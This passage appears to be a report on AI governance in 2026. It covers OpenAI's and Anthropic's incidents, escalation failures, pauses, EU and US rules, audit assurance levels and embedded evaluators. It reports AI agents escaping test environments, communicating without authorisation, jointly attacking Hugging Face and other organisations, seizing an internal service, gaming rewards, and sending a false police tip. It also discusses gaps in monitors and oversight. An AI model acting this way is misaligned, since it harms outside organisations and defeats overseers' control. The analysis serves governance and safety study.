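Since April 2026, the Trust has been able not only to choose directors but also to ask outside experts to review a Risk Report and to refuse reviewers it considers too friendly to Anthropic. This could give it a second opinion like the one internal auditors give a board. But the trustees have to know when to ask for a review, and much of what they know comes from Anthropic's briefings. Internal auditors work in the company all year with access to its records and staff, so they can find problems that nobody thought to mention in a briefing.

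The Trust does not prevent Anthropic's board from appointing a chief audit executive, and trust-appointed directors would probably make better use of the audit reports than most directors. Going public may lead both Anthropic and OpenAI to create such a role. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the OECD summary. A listing would require each company to have an audit committee, which usually oversees the accounts. The directors would have to decide whether the committee's auditors should also examine the tests for dangerous abilities.

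## What do the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about governance in operation?

A policy can give someone the power to stop dangerous work, and in 2026 outsiders got a much closer look at whether and how developers use that power. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies halted some of their work and published long accounts of the incidents. The dates in these accounts show how long staff took to notice a problem, tell the right people and act.

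### The warnings at OpenAI

Most of the dates come from two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, its technical report on the incident and the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent sending unauthorised messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
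| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging such messages | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Hacking evaluations resumed |
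| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping evaluations of this type |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the attack began.

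By 27 June, the responders had discovered that agents were communicating without permission. This is the most important detail for governance because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were still unaware of this, or of what it meant, on 5 July. They had the service repaired, and the evaluations restarted two days later. By then, OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem twice, but neither time did the information reach the people who needed it.

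### Failed controls and failed governance

Some of the failures were in risk management. The test environment did not contain the agents, partly because of previously unknown software flaws that a company with perfect reporting lines could also have had. OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards so it could measure its models' full abilities.

The failure to pass on the warnings in May and June was a governance failure. The gap in monitoring was partly technical and partly a governance failure. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Building a good monitor is a technical job, but somebody also has to decide which work it must cover and check that it does.

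OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. It already had a documented incident response plan, and has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Part of the problem was how the company classified the event. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody wanted. A security engineer may reasonably consider the job done after closing a software flaw, while an alignment researcher would probably have asked why the agents were cooperating at all.

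Under a new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

An order to stop using a model is less effective if the company doesn't know everywhere the model is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models involved had ended, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

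### What outsiders checked

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days at the company. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

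OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it kept in mind that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but it stands by its findings.

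METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned remedies, so it confirmed very little about what the managers did, although it confirmed a lot about the agents. OpenAI's account is the only source for the missed warning in May, the advice on 27 June and the decision to restart on 7 July. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but it could have left out others.

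METR has since described the access a thorough investigation would need, which according to The Decoder includes running the models, reading complete transcripts, searching the training data and interviewing staff. Most of that would help explain a model's behaviour, but someone investigating governance would learn more from the interviews, along with alert logs, staff messages and the minutes of any meeting that approved a restart.

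### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all such evaluations that day, had identified three incidents by the next day, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account on 30 July.

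Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The review also missed a break-in from January. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts they had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September.

| Case | Event | Company found it | Company told those affected | Company told the public |
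|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

The controls failed at the boundary between developer and evaluator. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside evaluator. For the first three, Anthropic identified the evaluator as Irregular and blamed a misunderstanding. Anthropic had written in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but they did, and neither company had checked this carefully enough. Developers hire evaluators as an independent check on their models, but the evaluators' own precautions also need checking. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

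Much less is public about escalation at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, who was responsible for reading the network logs, or when staff had to tell the leadership about an incident. He also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Casar writes as a critic, but these are the right questions to ask about governance.

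Anthropic also revised its first account of the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. It has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to confidential information from its staff.

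Other incidents took even longer to be discovered or reported. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers an October report whose incidents include a false homicide tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. On 10 September, the Australian government received a report about access to a Medicare portal in June, more than ten weeks earlier.

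### Decisions to stop

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

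OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. On 26 August it wrote that this run would wait while smaller experiments provided more evidence that its safeguards worked. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the run restarted. The experiments may have been almost finished on the 26th, but outsiders cannot tell whether the run restarted because the evidence was good enough or because the company had waited long enough.

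The second pause followed another incident, on 20 September, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found several ways out and that it made repairs before restarting.

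The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. There is no public sign that anyone outside the company had to agree before training resumed.

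OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do in internal tests. Of the decisions of 2026, this comes closest to the example of the release nine days away, because a bad test result changed a plan before the model reached the public.

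Some of Anthropic's decisions to stop came before any of these incidents became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them back into use only after repairs. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

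These decisions delayed valuable work, so both companies evidently have people who can stop it and sometimes do. But this is limited evidence of good governance, which must also be able to stop an executive who wants to go ahead, the hard part in the fictional release. OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused because an independent person insisted or because the chief executive agreed that it was wise. In the second case, the pauses are evidence of the chief executive's judgement that month, but not of what would happen if that judgement changed.

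### What is public about the boards

OpenAI's technical report says that executive leadership received regular updates during the response and that the company's remedies went through its usual safety governance, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. But it describes the committee's role only in general terms and dates none of its decisions, so the report does not show whether the committee demanded the August pause, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

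OpenAI's board had probably received warnings about security before. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, relaying a Reuters investigation in November, reports that five people familiar with the matter said concerns about the company's security had reached its executives and board. The concerns included broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects have separate, restricted systems. If the five people are right, the directors had been warned and the question is what they did with the warning, which is a different board-level problem from the one in May and June.

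The Anthropic accounts focus on what the models did and how staff responded. It would be worth asking the company whether the July incidents counted as a breach serious enough to require prompt notice to the board, and who decided.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, has probably affected many judgements about OpenAI. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account published the same day says they "should" have. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim, but an earlier response might not have prevented it. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, yet its agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

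A fairer test is what a competent person would have done with only the information available at the time. For 27 June, this depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $100,000 and prevents an incident costing $50 million if the alert is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds

100,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.2%

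With these invented figures, staff should have paused even if 99% of such alerts were false. But people who keep stopping work for false alarms soon learn to ignore alerts. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend than the advice on 27 June, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. The failure to tell the leaders what staff had seen the agents doing is even harder to excuse, because reporting it did not require anyone to predict the attack.

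Testing a remedy against a past incident can also make it look more effective than it is. OpenAI states that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so this isn't an independent test. Anthropic reported a less favourable result for one of its new kinds of monitor, which would still have missed the incident that most worried the company, although its live monitors would have caught it.

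### Missing denominators and the cost of disclosure

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often governance fails. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though they did show that the risk was real. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations and that about 700 joined the attack, or at least 0.7%. OpenAI's rate was higher, but in July Anthropic had disclosed more incidents, three to OpenAI's one. Neither comparison measures governance. To do that, we would need to know how many worrying alerts each company received and how many reached someone with the power to stop the work. The published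 accounts concentrate on cases that went wrong.

Counting incidents also penalises companies that look for them. One developer might have 10 incidents, find 80% of them and publish all it finds, while another has 30, finds 20% and publishes half of those. The public would then see eight incidents at the safer developer and three at the more dangerous one. After its fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's wider review led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that has never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose and could look better than both.

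The same applies to the quality of an account, since we can criticise the advice given on 27 June only because OpenAI published it. Anthropic also deserves more credit for disclosure than OpenAI, because it told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, while OpenAI came forward after its victim had already announced the attack.

### Did the developers follow their own safety frameworks?

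An incident does not necessarily mean that a company broke its safety framework. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, which such frameworks require. It never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage, so a rule about releases would not have applied. A company can also break its rules for months without any visible harm.

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August disclosed a lapse of this quieter kind. The company relies on automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A commentary on the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk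 rating because of it.

This is far more serious than the tests Anthropic once finished three days late. The company published its previous Risk Report in February, while the filters were still off for those conversations. Anyone who relied on that report, including the directors who received it, was using an assessment based on the mistaken assumption that the filters were working everywhere they should have been. An internal auditor with no expertise in biology could have found the gap by comparing where the filters were supposed to run with where they did.

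Anthropic also admitted that it had accidentally trained on a model's private reasoning in some training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the mistake to several software errors and rebuilt the system.

A company's reports of its own lapses are credible because it gains little by inventing them, but they cover only what it looked for and chose to publish. The allegations against OpenAI come from its opponent in a lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued in November and cited at least 80 cyber incidents. According to Inc. Russia, he claims that OpenAI knew of the dangers, ran hazardous tests without adequate protection and misled consumers about its technology's reliability. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that all large developers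 share. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

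## What must developers now show to regulators and auditors?

Almost everything outsiders know about the missed warnings at OpenAI and the filters Anthropic left off comes from what the two companies chose to publish. Laws in Europe and some American states now require, or will soon require, certain disclosures, and in autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These arrangements reach different levels of the maturity ladder. Some produce only a document, while others could let an outsider verify that a committee exists, that it has used its powers, or that managers fixed the faults it found.

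### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act states these duties in broad terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet the safety and security duties. Companies don't have to sign the Code and may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

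Commitment 8 of the Code deals with governance. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities, which correspond closely to the Three Lines Model.

| Responsibility | Who would hold it | Place in the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | The board, above the three lines |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
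| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with the support of internal audit or an equivalent | Third line, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Unlike the risk management article in the 2023 draft AI Act, the Code names a risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal audit, but only as examples. A company that adopts the arrangement in the table is presumed to have met the requirement, but companies may divide the responsibilities differently to suit their structure. The Code lists internal auditors as possible providers of assurance, but only "if available".

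In the example of the release nine days away, the product executive would own the risk, so someone else would have to monitor it. That is an improvement, but this part of the Code doesn't give the monitor a veto. The executive would also find it harder to hide the decision to raise the threshold from 60% to 70%, because signatories must record how and why they update their frameworks and give the European Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

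Commitment 8 also covers resources and risk culture. Management bodies must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code suggests signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. These signs belong on the upper rungs of the ladder, since a survey could reveal that staff are afraid to use a well-written escalation procedure. But they are only examples, and a signatory could choose easier ones, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff.

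### What the AI Office can find out

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, including its description of who is responsible for what. Before a release, it normally also receives a report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider took part in the tests, the company must justify this. The public may see only summaries.

At least once a year, signatories must assess whether they followed their own framework and list any lapses and the reasons for them. The assessments could provide evidence that a company uses its procedures, although the company assesses itself. The rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention these assessments, so officials may have to ask for them.

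Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly can report later. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so under the five-day rule it would have had until 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

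The final report must explain the root cause, including what the model did and which safeguards failed. The Code doesn't explicitly require the company to say who received earlier warnings or why nobody acted on them. OpenAI could have described its agents' behaviour thoroughly without mentioning the advice that staff gave on 27 June.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Under the AI Act, it can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office would learn much more about governance from committee minutes and alert logs than from the documents companies have to send it, but it would need officials who know which minutes to request.

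### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It relies mainly on publication. Large developers, which BillTrack50 defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the framework has to cover internal governance. Developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security.

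Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also let employees report dangers anonymously within the company. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. This gives directors information that doesn't come through the chief executive, which OpenAI's board reportedly lacked in 2023.

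The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework, so promises in a framework are now enforceable. Each penalty is modest, at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large. The rule also gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in frameworks, as xAI did before the law took effect.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. For governance, a published framework is limited because it reaches only the second rung.

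New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits will reveal more about governance if auditors see records of real decisions, not only the policies that were supposed to guide them.

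### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, internal controls cover what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer.

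On paper, this is close to the structure that Schuett recommended, and it could change practice. Anthropic's policy, for example, sends Risk Reports to the whole board, so the company would have to designate a committee. But the second layer is vague. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the team must ensure that controls "are operating as intended" and that "any issues are remediated". A team that repairs a control and then certifies it is checking its own work. The team could be an internal audit function, or a group of engineers who answer to the head of research and copy the committee on their findings.

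Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord's text acknowledges that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

| Instrument | Applies to | What the public gets | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, though the AI Act's duties apply either way | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
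| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Frameworks and reports on models, with redactions | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Frameworks and reports on models | A state oversight office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
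| White House Accord | Six signatories | Nothing specified in the four layers | An auditor the company chooses | No legal penalty |

The Accord is an announcement, so by itself it reaches only the first rung. A company that carries it out would set up a committee and an audit team, and the committee's minutes could eventually show whether it used its powers. The signatories have not promised to publish those minutes or the auditors' findings.

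### Four levels of assurance

When a developer says it worked with an independent auditor, it could mean three weeks of testing through a public interface or three years with full access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. At higher levels, auditors get more time and access, and rely less on the company's word. Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so they have an interest in demand for it growing.

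They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor can make it by examining the best-known product but not a riskier internal model. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could easily have missed OpenAI's research model this way. An auditor can also make the error by testing one configuration and assuming that it runs everywhere. Someone who had tested Anthropic's biological weapons filters on ordinary customers' conversations could have found them effective without discovering that they were off for contractors.

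| Level | Duration and rough cost | Evidence about governance | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | The company's policies and documents have no glaring gaps |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company followed its release procedure in the cases examined |
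| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, with continuous access to relevant internal communications | The company follows its procedures in major decisions as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, and surprise inspections | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

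The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

For governance, the largest gain comes from moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can confirm what a company has documented but cannot detect whether its practice differs. At OpenAI in June, such an auditor would have found a written incident response plan and probably looked no further. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for the escalation logs and seen how far the warnings of May and June were escalated. Those logs are evidence of whether people use a procedure, which is the fourth rung of the ladder. Auditors can obtain this evidence without any advance in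 computer science.

An AAL-2 auditor still examines only a sample. Suppose managers made 40 exceptions to safety rules in a year and four of them were improper. An auditor who picks ten at random has a chance of missing all four of

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 30%

The chance is higher if the company picks the ten. AAL-3 auditors would see every major decision and stay long enough to check whether managers fixed the faults the auditors reported, which is the top rung. But even they could not establish how much a board committee reduces the chance of a catastrophe. That would require comparing many companies over many years, and the bank researchers who made such comparisons did not agree.

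### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including how fully monitors cover its use and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

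On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since interpreted the commitment quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team's six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say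 publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

Anthropic does not give every independent evaluator these rights. METR is so far the only one in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

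On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a limited subject. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

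These are useful technical subjects, but none of the four is assigned to find out who can stop a release or whether bad news reaches the board. The rules on talking to staff would also make such an investigation difficult. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule might well deter an engineer from reporting that a manager had ignored a warning.

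Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. On the published terms, he is right about the pledge, since most employees can read Slack and talk to their colleagues.

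Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the bank examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that examiners represent an authority with legal power over the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on actual decisions. METR could plausibly reach the fourth rung by reporting how Anthropic used its procedures, but Anthropic decides whether anyone has to act on the report.

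### Objections to outside auditing

An auditor who depends on the audited company for money may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but they admit that an auditor may still hope for more work. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need annual fees of about $10 million to stay within the 10% limit, which is difficult with so few frontier developers to audit. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to fund the audit. Non-profit evaluators can also depend on a developer for access, without which they may have nothing to evaluate.

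Qualified auditors are also scarce. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies, so excluding all of them could leave too few. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and let other specialists contribute if they disclose theirs. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has could affect both assessments. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. This is a strong objection to relying on METR alone, but it applies less to a narrow governance audit, such as checking whether a committee received the test results before or after a release.

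Confidentiality limits what auditors can publish, but they can give the full report to the board and a shorter one to the public. Anthropic withholds some material even from METR, including customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged communications. The privileged communications could matter most for governance, because companies often involve lawyers as soon as something goes wrong, and the frankest account of who knew what may be in a message to a lawyer. METR could still reconstruct much of what happened from the dates of alerts and meetings.

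Box-ticking is a more serious problem for the EU Code than for embedded evaluators, because a company can fill every role in the Code's table and ignore the people it appoints. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body could punish an auditor who accepted an organisation chart as proof of oversight, but would have more trouble dealing with one who asked suitable questions but was misled by the company's answers.

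Smaller developers face the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000–600,000 would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 6–12% for a start-up with $5 million. The Code therefore lets small and medium-sized companies give oversight to a single director instead of a committee, and SB 53 exempts developers below its revenue threshold from its heaviest duties. This relief is reasonable as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. If a company with 30 employees could train a model as capable as OpenAI's, revenue would be a poor guide to which developers need an auditor.
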